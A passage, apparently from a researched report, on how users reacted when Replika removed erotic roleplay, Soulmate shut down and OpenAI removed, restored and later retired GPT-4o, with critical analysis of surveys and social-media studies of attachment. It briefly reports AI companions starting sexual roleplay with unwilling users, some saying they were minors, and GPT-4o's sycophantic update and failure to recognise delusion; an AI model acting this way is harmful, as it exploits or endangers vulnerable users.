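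Luka removed erotic roleplay worldwide at about the same time. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) dates the change to 3 February and describes it as a response to the order. But Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and Luka's chief executive, told Reuters that the decision had nothing to do with Italy or investor pressure. She said she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards before anyone made her, and wanted to allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance".

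Her account has some merit. The order covered only users in Italy, and Luka complied by blocking them, so filtering conversations in Denver did not help it comply. But on 31 March Luka wrote to the authority asking it to lift the order, and listed new limits on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken in response. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the authority's later decision on the case, summarises the letter. Most likely the order prompted the change, and Luka decided its form and extent.

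The authority's later actions also had little to do with erotic content for adults. On 22 June 2023 it suspended the ban, subject to six conditions. Luka had to show users in Italy a new privacy policy, ask for their age at registration, stop rejected children from entering a different date of birth, and make it easy for people to see or delete their data. It also had to submit plans to keep out under-18s and let users flag inappropriate replies. Luka had voluntarily gone further in a letter of 14 June, promising to block sexual conversations for users in Italy once the service returned and to sell them a version that was romantic but not sexual.

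In April 2025 the authority ruled that Luka had broken data protection law. According to the Garante's press release *AI* (May 2025), it fined the company €5 million because, on the date of the original order, Luka had identified no legal basis for using personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages. The authority also found Luka's newer age checks deficient and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. Luka appealed. By then the app was operating in Italy again, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Later state rules have affected companion features more directly. In China, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed theirs on the day new rules took effect in July 2026, according to Sixth Tone.

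### Seven weeks of complaint

After the change, the chatbot answered sexual advances with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had designated her as his wife in the app. He called her "a shell of her former self". Another user, Andrew McCarroll, told Reuters that the company had "basically lobotomized" his Replika and that "the person I knew is gone." On Reddit, where many users gathered, moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

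Luka and its customers also disagreed about what it had sold them. Kuyda said that the company had never promised adult content and that users had discovered it on their own. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company had put more emphasis on sexual roleplay once it saw that this brought in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that, though she acknowledged that the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, described advertisements for "spicy selfies" that were often aimed at single people. It also reported complaints from 2021 that companions had started erotic roleplay with users who did not want it, including some who had said they were minors.

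Some of the anger therefore came from customers who had paid for a feature and lost it. Kenneth Hanson and Hannah Bolthouse studied the Reddit discussions and included one such complaint in the title of their 2024 paper. It compared the change to removing the guns or cars from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. A player could be angry about that without grieving for anyone. But they also found users who said their companions' personalities had changed. De Freitas and colleagues infer that the update also affected users of the free version, who had no erotic roleplay to lose.

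To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. A language model trained to classify emotional tone sorted the posts into positive, negative and neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to about 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from about 24 to about 60. The total number of posts also quadrupled, so the negative share rose less steeply, from about a quarter to nearly two fifths. The negative share stayed high for almost a month.

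Forums can become more negative for many reasons, so the researchers made two comparisons. In 2022 the negative share had barely changed between the weeks before and after 3 February, which makes a seasonal cause unlikely. The negative share fell slightly after Luka released the "Ask Replika" update in June 2023, so Replika's users evidently did not protest at every change.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of the feature removal from that of the Italian ban, because the researchers divided the posts at 3 February, the day the ban became public. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that a second program had labelled as sad. They agreed that 65 expressed sadness explicitly, 60 connected it with changes in the person's Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika altogether. So the program overcounted sadness, but most of the real sadness was about the companion rather than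 the ban.

The number of posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, but those 63 made up only 0.65 per cent of posts after the update. Claims of a mental health crisis among users therefore need some care, although even a small number of suicidal people is serious. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Nobody outside Luka knows how many people got refunds or cancelled.

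On 18 March, Reuters reported Kuyda's position that Replika no longer allowed adult content. Six days later, she announced on Facebook and Reddit that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that a common thread in users' stories was the loss of their Replika's personality and of a unique relationship. She said the only way to make up for this was "to give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later would not get erotic roleplay, and Luka would consult psychologists and relationship experts in building a separate app for romance.

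Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three the next morning, after his cats woke him. "It feels wonderful to have her back," he told Tong in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. But he was already worried that the developers would now forget her as an obsolete model.

A week later, in its letter of 31 March, Luka described the same arrangement to the Italian authority as a restriction. It said it had limited sexual conversations to people who were active users on 1 February and made them unavailable to anyone new. Luka had presented the change to users as a restoration, and both descriptions were accurate.

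### How attached Replika's users were

De Freitas and colleagues ran two surveys to find out what kind of bond explained the reaction. In the first, 101 people recruited from four Replika forums on Reddit rated their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a favourite app and their Replika. They rated how satisfied they were with each relationship and how much they could rely on it when things went wrong. They also showed how close they felt by choosing from seven pairs of circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping.

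Replika ranked above the close friend and everything else except the family member on all three measures. According to the paper's abstract, users felt closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the survey asked about a close friend, which is a slightly weaker test. The respondents were also unusual in feeling about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people.

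In the second survey, 120 users imagined that various things no longer existed, then rated out of 100 how far they agreed that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning. Replika averaged 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite brand (47), a car, a voice assistant, a game character and another app. But users did not expect to be more disappointed or frustrated by losing Replika than by losing the app or the car. These ratings are predictions, and people are often poor at predicting how long a loss will hurt.

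Both surveys recruited people through fan communities, which limits what the results can show. Two of the four forums in the first survey were called "replika_uncensored" and "replikarefuge", names that suggest strong feelings about the filters. Kuyda helped the researchers post the second survey on Replika's official channels, which people who had left in disgust were less likely to read. The average age was 31 in the first survey and 52 in the second, so neither group can be taken as typical of users, and the average user may well be less attached than either group.

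The Reddit posts have a similar weakness. They came from 3,784 people, fewer than one in 500 of the users Luka claimed. De Freitas and colleagues accept that their samples are not representative and argue that a subculture is worth studying for its own sake. That is reasonable for understanding attachment, but less helpful for predicting how many customers will object to a shutdown. Still, a company under protest hears from the people who write in, and 3,784 people can produce a lot of complaints.

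### When the companion no longer seems the same

Users who said that Luka had lobotomised their companions were complaining about more than the loss of sex. De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction through identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on psychological research, which began from the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiments, into how people judge whether somebody remains the same person through change. People in these studies give most weight to moral character and personality. Similarly, relatives of patients with dementia-like diseases are more likely to feel that a patient has become somebody else if he turns cruel than if he forgets names.

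If people judge chatbots the same way, it matters a great deal which behaviour a company removes. Luka kept the avatar and the name but changed how the companion responded to affection. To a user in a romance with it, this looked like rejection by a partner whose character seemed to have changed overnight. In a supplementary experiment, users judged that removing erotic roleplay, or making the companion generally cold, disrupted its identity more than removing its facial expressions did.

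De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether letting users return to an old version would help. They recruited users of various companion apps through Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and kept the 320 who had named a genuine companion app. Most thought of their companion as a friend, and 77 per cent had no subscription, so this group was probably closer to ordinary users than the fans on Reddit. Some were asked to imagine an update that made their companion cold and led it to reject their attempts to spend time together, while others imagined an update that changed nothing. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the old version.

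Among people who imagined their companion turning cold, average mourning was 51 out of 100 without the option to return to the old version and 39 with it. This was still higher than the average of 16 among people who had the option but whose companion had not changed. People who read of neither a change nor a way back averaged 8. The researchers suggest that offering the old version made people suspect a hidden difference even when nothing had changed. A company that keeps old versions available to reassure users may therefore worry some who would otherwise have noticed nothing.

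In the last experiment, 302 users of companion apps imagined that their companion had been improved. Some read that it now understood language much better. Others read that it could talk to over 8,000 people at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them, an idea taken from the film *Her*. Both groups agreed that the app had become more capable.

| What users imagined | Sense that the companion had changed identity (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
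|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better command of language | 46 | 21 |
| In love with hundreds of others | 57 | 40 |

When an AI's language improved, people were much more likely to see it as a different individual, but they hardly mourned the old one. They were far more upset when a change damaged the relationship. This matters for retirements because a developer that withdraws a model nearly always replaces it with a more capable one. Some users will accept the replacement as somebody new and be content, but others will find it colder and won't be consoled by its higher scores on ability tests.

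Because participants were assigned to different imagined updates, the experiments are good evidence that the kind of change affects how people expect to feel. They are weaker evidence that identity discontinuity is the reason, because participants answered questions about identity and mourning on the same page, and someone upset by the scenario might have given high answers to both. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on such relationships, mentions a further survey from the same project, of Replika users shortly after the real update. Those who saw a greater change in their companion's identity also reported more mourning and worse mental health. This confirms that perceived identity change and mourning go together outside imagined scenarios, but it doesn't show which comes first.

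### Soulmate closes

Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down in September 2023. Its users had about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, noticed people discussing the closure online and saw a rare chance to question them while it was happening. Her university gave ethical approval for the study within about 24 hours.

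In the days before and after Soulmate's shutdown, Banks collected written answers from 58 users to open questions about the loss, what they had decided to do and how they were coping. Most described a complicated experience that was both emotional and technical, and called it a death, some metaphorically and some literally. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," said a man called Mike about his companion, Anne. A few participants were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University's iSchool, where Banks works.

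Banks told the journal *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American republished, that the users who spoke of literal death understood that the chatbot was not a real person. Their attitude, she said, was roughly that the feelings were real even if the companion wasn't. Explaining how language models work will not talk such users out of their grief. A company that tries to soften opposition by reminding them that a model is only software would be telling them something they already know.

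Banks's study can't show how common such grief was. The app had thousands of users, and her participants had answered an appeal on a forum where people were already discussing the closure. Users who weren't upset would have had little reason to reply. She asked open questions to learn what forms the experience took, and the 58 careful answers are useful for that.

Most participants coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform. In *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?*, Dawson (2023) gives the name Felix to an IT specialist from Finland who had been with his companion, Samantha, for five months. Felix told Samantha that the new rulers of her world were shutting it down and that he had to rescue her. Banks found that users often worked through the coming loss with their companions in this way. The chatbots' replies may have strengthened some people's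 wish to save them, although the users had brought up the subject and supplied the story.

It is unclear how good these copies were. A user can carry over a description of the persona and perhaps some old conversations, but not the model that produced the replies or the company's private settings, so identity discontinuity should be a problem for the copies too. It may trouble users less if they rebuild the persona themselves and can keep adjusting it until it sounds right. *After the lights go out*, a 2026 study of reactions to a shutdown in China, summarises earlier research which found that some Replika users also tried to recreate their relationships on other services.

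This kind of rescue has very different safety implications from what Moxie's owners did when they kept their robots running on replacement servers. Felix could move Samantha without restarting anything that Soulmate's owner had switched off. If the underlying model had been dangerous, it would have stayed off while users rebuilt their companions on another model. But if the danger lay in the persona itself, such as a character that encouraged its user to self-harm, moving the character would move the danger too.

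*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how companion apps should end, reports that Soulmate users also held digital funerals. It argues that discontinuing a companion is often essential and becomes traumatic when a company gives users no help with the transition. The comparison with Replika only weakly supports this argument. People grieved in both cases, although Soulmate gave a week's notice and Replika gave none, and nobody has measured the two groups on the same scale. The notice did give Soulmate users time to say goodbye and save things.

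### Why only Replika's users got their companions back

Users of both Replika and Soulmate talked of partners and of death, so differences in attachment don't explain why Luka reversed its decision and Soulmate stayed closed. The two groups differed much more in their positions as customers.

Luka wanted to stay in business, and it had offended its paying customers. Erotic roleplay and the option of having a Replika as a partner or spouse were both subscription features. If all 250,000 subscribers had paid the annual fee of about $70, revenue would have been about $17.5 million a year. Luka also got most of its customers by word of mouth, so angry forum posts threatened future sales as well as current ones. In Hirschman's terms, subscribers' voice was effective because they could also threaten exit. Soulmate's subscribers had no such leverage because its owner, like the maker of Moxie, was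 closing the service anyway.

Giving way was also much cheaper for Luka. It was still running the app and evidently had the earlier version, or something close enough to satisfy Butterworth, so it could restore the old behaviour by adding a setting. Soulmate's owner would have had to keep running an entire service indefinitely for people who were upset about losing it. Replika's users also had seven weeks to press their case while the app stayed open, compared with one week for Soulmate's users. The Soulmate users in Banks's study mostly seem to have put their energy into trying to rescue their companions.

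Users in Italy were a third group. They had lost all access to Replika, a heavier loss than one feature, and the restoration in March did not help them because the ban was still in force. It lasted until late June, when the Garante suspended it on conditions about privacy and children's access. The conditions did not address users' grief. Luka's promise to the authority also meant that an Italian who had joined years earlier would return to a companion without erotic roleplay. A regulator loses no revenue when customers leave, but there is no good record of how hard Italian users protested, so the case does not show that the authority withstood a campaign.

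Luka's reversal is a more troubling precedent than it first appears. Kuyda had presented the removal as a matter of safety and ethics, and the clearest danger anyone had identified was sexual conversation with children. Yet Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February have erotic roleplay back, and according to the Garante it had never checked their ages. Children were probably rarer among these users than among new ones, since the feature required a subscription, and Luka told the authority that it was developing ways to spot minors from their conversations. But Luka had chosen the date for its bearing on attachment, to separate people who had a companion to lose from people who did not.

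## The removal and return of GPT-4o, August 2025

OpenAI promised to bring back GPT-4o about a day after removing it, whereas Luka had taken seven weeks to give Replika's users back what it had removed. ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app, and it had 700 million weekly users, about 350 times as many as Luka had claimed in 2023. Only a small minority of ChatGPT's users seem to have had a strong bond with it.

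### What the launch took away

On 7 August OpenAI began moving people on its free, Plus ($20 a month), Pro ($200 a month) and Team (small business) plans to GPT-5. The release notes that Willison copied that week listed eight models for retirement, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Each account lost these models when it received GPT-5. OpenAI was still completing the rollout the next day, so some people lost GPT-4o before others.

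According to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*, enterprise customers kept the old models for another week. Edwards (2025), in *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, contrasts the treatment of consumers with that of API users, who get advance notice when OpenAI retires a model. Consumers, the users most likely to have a personal bond with GPT-4o, therefore had the least warning. In a forum post, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, one user made the unconfirmed claim that the company had assured them in writing in June that the model would stay.

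GPT-5 also took over existing conversations, so someone who reopened a long-running chat with GPT-4o found the old messages intact but a different model answering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 August list four new preset personalities, including a "Listener" that the company described as warm and laid-back. But a preset is a style, and people who missed GPT-4o wanted that particular model.

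TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) also attributes the removal to OpenAI's wish to simplify the choice of models. This addressed a real problem, since most people had never switched from the default. According to figures from Altman, quoted by Willison (2025) on 10 August, the launch raised the share of free users who used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) on a given day from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Among Plus users, the share rose from 7 to 24 per cent.

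GPT-5 was supposed to pass each user's message to a faster or slower model as needed. On launch day this switcher broke for several hours, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported that users also complained of short replies and of reaching their usage limits too quickly. So people who compared GPT-5 with the familiar GPT-4o on the first day were using a GPT-5 that wasn't working properly.

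### The promise of 8 August

The day after the launch, Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. GPT-4o was the most common subject, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. One user wrote that "GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman replied that this was an evocative image and that OpenAI was "working on something now".

In a later answer in the same thread, Altman wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and promised, "we are going to bring it back for plus users". He added that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. According to Willison (2025), Altman posted the answer at about 11:54 am Pacific time on Friday 8 August. In a post on X that day, which Willison also preserved, he repeated that Plus users could choose to continue with GPT-4o. He also promised to double their GPT-5 limits and to show more clearly which model was answering.

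OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o was public by Friday 8 August, when MacRumors reported it. Several reports put the reversal later. Platformer dates it to Sunday 10 August, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* refers to posts over the weekend. Altman posted again that weekend, conceding that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

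GPT-4o came back in stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), updated on 9 August, reported that users could switch on older models in their settings. On 12 August OpenAI announced that GPT-4o was "back in the model picker for all paid users by default". Altman posted the same news on X, adding, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (Gülen, 2025) shows Altman's post about the 12 August changes dated 13 August, probably because of a time difference.

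Also on 12 August, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that not keeping GPT-4o available, at least for a while, had been "a miss". *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) reports that the "level of attachment" had surprised Turley. On 15 August, OpenAI announced a warmer GPT-5 that would say things like "Good question" and briefly acknowledge a user's circumstances. The company said its own tests showed no increase in sycophancy, or excessive flattery.

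### Who got GPT-4o back

Altman's first promise covered only Plus subscribers. Lai reproduces a post by someone with a Team account who had no access to GPT-4o and wrote that they had "lost Solace today". The 12 August announcement covered all paid users, so it should have restored this person's access.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, so people on the free plan had to subscribe if they wanted it. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that free accounts couldn't use any of the older models. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 monthly fee would leave many vulnerable users without their companion. Some free users might have grieved for GPT-4o as much as subscribers did.

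From 12 August, paying users could also turn on a setting that restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 to the menu. GPT-4.5 returned only for Pro subscribers because, Altman explained, "it costs a lot of GPUs" (the specialised chips that run the models).

### What the protesters wrote

Lai's study is the fullest record of how users argued for GPT-4o. She used X's search tool to collect 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, posted from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers marked which of ten themes each post contained, and found attachment in 402 posts (27 per cent) and instrumental dependency in 192 (13 per cent).

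Fifty-nine per cent of posts matched none of the ten themes. Lai kept replies and did not remove automated accounts, so the collection includes a good deal of conversation around the protest. About two thirds of the 611 posts that matched at least one theme expressed attachment. The share is lower among all posts under the hashtag. Both measures are defensible, but the first covers only posts that gave a recognisable reason or feeling.

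It is also unclear how Lai separated attachment from dependency. Her main text gives parasocial bonding, a one-sided emotional connection, as an example of attachment, but her appendix lists it under instrumental dependency, next to productivity and automation. If the researchers counted posts as the appendix describes, some of the 13 per cent were also about an emotional bond, and the percentages do not fully separate the two motives.

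Most of the nine days fell after Altman's promise. Some posts thanked OpenAI for bringing GPT-4o back, and most of the later ones can't have influenced a decision the company had already announced. The median post also had only 440 views and 13 likes. Reddit probably mattered more to the reversal, since Altman was answering questions there when he made the promise.

Lai also tested whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to write about their rights. A computer program searched each post for phrases about lost choice and for phrases about rights, such as demands for consent or a say in decisions. Rights language was 1.85 times as common in posts that mentioned lost choice (27.7 per cent) as in those that did not (14.9 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.28 to 2.68, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but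 the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

The programme graded mentions of lost choice from 1 to 3, giving the highest grade to words such as "forced" and "imposed". Of the 31 posts at that grade, 16 (51.6 per cent) used rights language. Lai calls this jump suggestive rather than definitive because it rests on so few posts. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent.

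The smaller ratio depends on the same 31 posts. Lai's percentages imply that only 83 posts mentioned lost choice and that 23 of these used rights language. Without the 31 most strongly worded posts, seven of the remaining 52 used it, or about 13 per cent, which is slightly below the rate among posts that never mentioned choice. The link between rights language and lost choice therefore appears only in posts that used the language of force, and a few prolific users could have written many of those.

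Lai interprets the pattern as a sign of reactance. In her abstract, she calls the coercive removal of choice "a key catalyst" of the protest, but the statistics can't establish that. Someone who already thinks of software in terms of consumer rights is more likely to write that a company "forced" a change on them. In the body of the paper, Lai treats the result only as an association.

By contrast, the language of grief, which covered friendship, loss and betrayal, was about as common in the 31 most strongly worded posts (12.9 per cent) as elsewhere. If this holds in larger samples, a company could avoid much of the argument about rights by making a change optional, but grieving users would still grieve when it finally retired the old model.

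### Japanese and English reactions

The *#keep4o* protest included Japanese speakers as well as English speakers. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, sorting each into one of six categories. Over 90 per cent of the posts came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Fifty-eight of the Japanese posts (78 per cent) expressed attachment, compared with 29 of the English ones (38 per cent). English speakers wrote more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI as a company.

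The share of posts expressing attachment was about twice as high in Japanese as in English (78% compared with 38%). Naito reports this difference as an odds ratio of 5.88, which can be misread as meaning that Japanese posts were nearly six times as likely to express attachment. The ratio compares odds of 58 to 16 for Japanese posts with odds of 29 to 47 for English posts.

Naito's method gives several reasons to doubt the size of the gap. He does not explain how he chose these 150 posts from all that matched his search terms, or how many people wrote them. Only he and a version of GPT-5 coded the posts, and he settled the disagreements himself. He also put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the category with the stronger tone. These posts were more common in Japanese, so this rule would have raised the Japanese figure more than the English one.

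Naito's reported Cohen's kappa of 0.82 also looks wrong. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance, so it should be lower than their plain rate of agreement. But Naito's and the model's codes differed on 27 of the 150 posts, which makes the plain rate exactly 82 per cent. With his categories, kappa would be nearer 0.70, which is still respectable. Some difference between the languages probably existed in this sample, because coding errors would have to fall almost entirely on the Japanese posts to erase it.

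Naito suggests a cultural explanation for the difference, that Japanese users tend to define themselves through relationships and therefore experienced the change as losing a partner, but he did not test it. Japanese users who post about GPT-4o on X may simply be a different kind of user from English speakers who do so. He limited the study to 48 hours because he thought GPT-5 could be treated as stable for that long, though Altman had announced changes to the switcher on 8 August.

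Naito also argues that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change a system, because safety updates become harder to make once users have bonded with it. His 150 posts show how some people reacted, but they don't measure how much the reaction harmed OpenAI, and no regulator was involved. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is better evidence for his argument.

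### How many users were attached

At a dinner with reporters the week after the launch, Altman said that "way under" 1 per cent of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI gave a more precise estimate in October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations that indicated heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to EMARKETER's summary, *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*.

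ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI found that the same share of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the two measures are separate and may describe different people.

The estimate gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't measure how many people were attached to GPT-4o in August. It covers ChatGPT as a whole, and OpenAI made it after most users had moved to GPT-5. It also includes only people whose conversations showed signs of unhealthy reliance, so it may leave out others who were fond of GPT-4o and would have been sad to lose it. The figure comes from OpenAI's own analysis of private conversations, which outsiders can't repeat.

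OpenAI had earlier evidence that such users existed. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

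Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had been closely tracking user attachment "for the past year or so". So Turley can't have been surprised that users became attached. The company seems to have misjudged how many users were attached to one particular model, or how loudly they would object when OpenAI removed it.

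### Why OpenAI gave way

Companies often hear complaints and carry on, so the feedback that Altman and OpenAI credited doesn't by itself explain such a quick reversal.

A reasonable guess is that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because it feared losing paying customers, though nobody at the company is on record giving that reason. OpenAI offered the model first to Plus subscribers and never restored it to free users. TechRepublic linked the decision to cancelled subscriptions, and a Reddit post in which a user wrote "I'm done" and accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes. But OpenAI published no cancellation figures. Altman said that ChatGPT had reached new daily highs and that API use had doubled within 48 hours, according to Barchart's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is very worried there are people who actually*. Those figures are evidence against a mass exit, although new free users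 could have hidden a loss of subscribers.

A shortage of computing capacity could also explain why OpenAI limited GPT-4o to subscribers. At the same dinner, Altman said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but couldn't offer them because it lacked the capacity. A company short of capacity might limit an extra model to paying customers even if none of them had threatened to leave.

There is firmer evidence that GPT-4o was easy to restore, since OpenAI was still running it for API customers. Altman attributed the limits on GPT-4.5 to the demand for chips, which shows that cost affected what came back. If GPT-4o had been as expensive to run, Plus users might have received an apology and a warmer GPT-5 instead. This is conjecture, but it is based on OpenAI's public explanation for restricting GPT-4.5.

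Faults in the launch made the removal harder to defend. OpenAI had told users that GPT-5 was better, but on the first day the switcher made GPT-5 perform worse. Altman's post of 8 August promised GPT-4o's return in the same list as repairs to the switcher and higher usage limits, so the company clearly treated the return as part of fixing a bad launch. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o withdrawn after a smooth launch, because the promise came with the repairs and nobody can tell how many complaints the repairs alone would have settled.

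Proper notice might not have prevented the trouble, although Altman and Turley both said that the mistake was removing GPT-4o suddenly. At the same launch, on 7 August, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would retire Standard Voice, an older way of speaking to ChatGPT aloud. On 9 September it kept the feature after all, because users had said it was "special to some folks". The notice may still have made the protest milder.

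OpenAI also didn't have to withdraw a safety warning to restore GPT-4o, because it had presented the removal as a way to simplify the product. Luka's chief executive, by contrast, had called the removal of erotic roleplay a matter of safety and ethics. No public statement from those days suggests that anyone at OpenAI argued for keeping GPT-4o off because it was dangerous, though someone may have done so privately without success.

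Yet OpenAI had reasons for concern about GPT-4o. It had rolled back an overly flattering update to the model in April, and days before launching GPT-5 it acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise delusion and emotional dependency. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published after the launch, OpenAI said that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o. By its own measurements, OpenAI had restored the riskier model, and the people who most wanted it back included those who relied on it emotionally.

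## GPT-4o's retirement, September 2025 to February 2026

On 2 September, three weeks after restoring GPT-4o for all paying users, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected, including GPT-4o. Its example was a conversation in which the system detected "signs of acute distress". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to trick into ignoring them.

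By late September, users were complaining loudly that GPT-4o's replies had changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the router. In a statement preserved by Willison (2025), he said the router chose a model for each message, so GPT-4o could return for the next reply, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He said the router was triggered by "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than the acute distress described in the earlier post. Someone grieving for a parent, for example, may be in no danger but would probably still trigger the router.

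People attached to GPT-4o lost access to it through the router in the conversations that mattered most to them. Other subscribers objected to losing control over something they paid for. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater", since OpenAI could silently override the user's choice. Users could not turn the router off, and Turley did not offer a way to do so.

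OpenAI kept the routing in September, although seven weeks earlier it had given way within a day over GPT-4o's removal. The routing was a safety measure, whereas the removal had been meant to simplify the menu. OpenAI was also under growing pressure over young users, and on 29 September it introduced parental controls. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, discusses these controls alongside the death of a teenager, Adam Raine. Routing was also easier to sustain than a removal because subscribers could still use GPT-4o for most of their messages.

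### The second removal

In late October, Altman took questions on a livestream, and more of them were about GPT-4o than any other topic. He acknowledged that the model was harmful to some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat reported that he later apologised for the phrasing but not for the argument. That month, OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, but it had not yet announced a schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

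OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It explained that it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention any danger from the model.

In August, Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users got 15 days. That was enough time to save conversations and organise a protest, but much less notice than developers had received for the matching version in the API.

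Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, cried when he heard that GPT-4o would be retired. He told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt the previous April, and that "getting rid of it is evil". More than half a dozen petitions drew over 20,000 signatures in total, though the same person could have signed several. One petition demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o." When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the removal, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that Altman did not directly address the retirement, though he said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more".

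OpenAI had expected some of this reaction. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that staff had worked on how to announce the retirement in a way that respected users. On 10 February, according to its release notes, OpenAI updated the style of GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models that would replace GPT-4o. It removed GPT-4o on 13 February as planned.

After the retirement, dated snapshots of GPT-4o from 2024 stayed available in the API for the time being. Some users had already begun using the API to set up their own chat programs, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they trained these programs on GPT-4o's output. But OpenAI soon withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the version closest to the one they had been talking to, from the API as well.

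Users who accepted GPT-5.1 as a replacement lost that model too. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to the company's help pages. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.1 was one of two models it shaped around these users' feedback.

### The lawsuits

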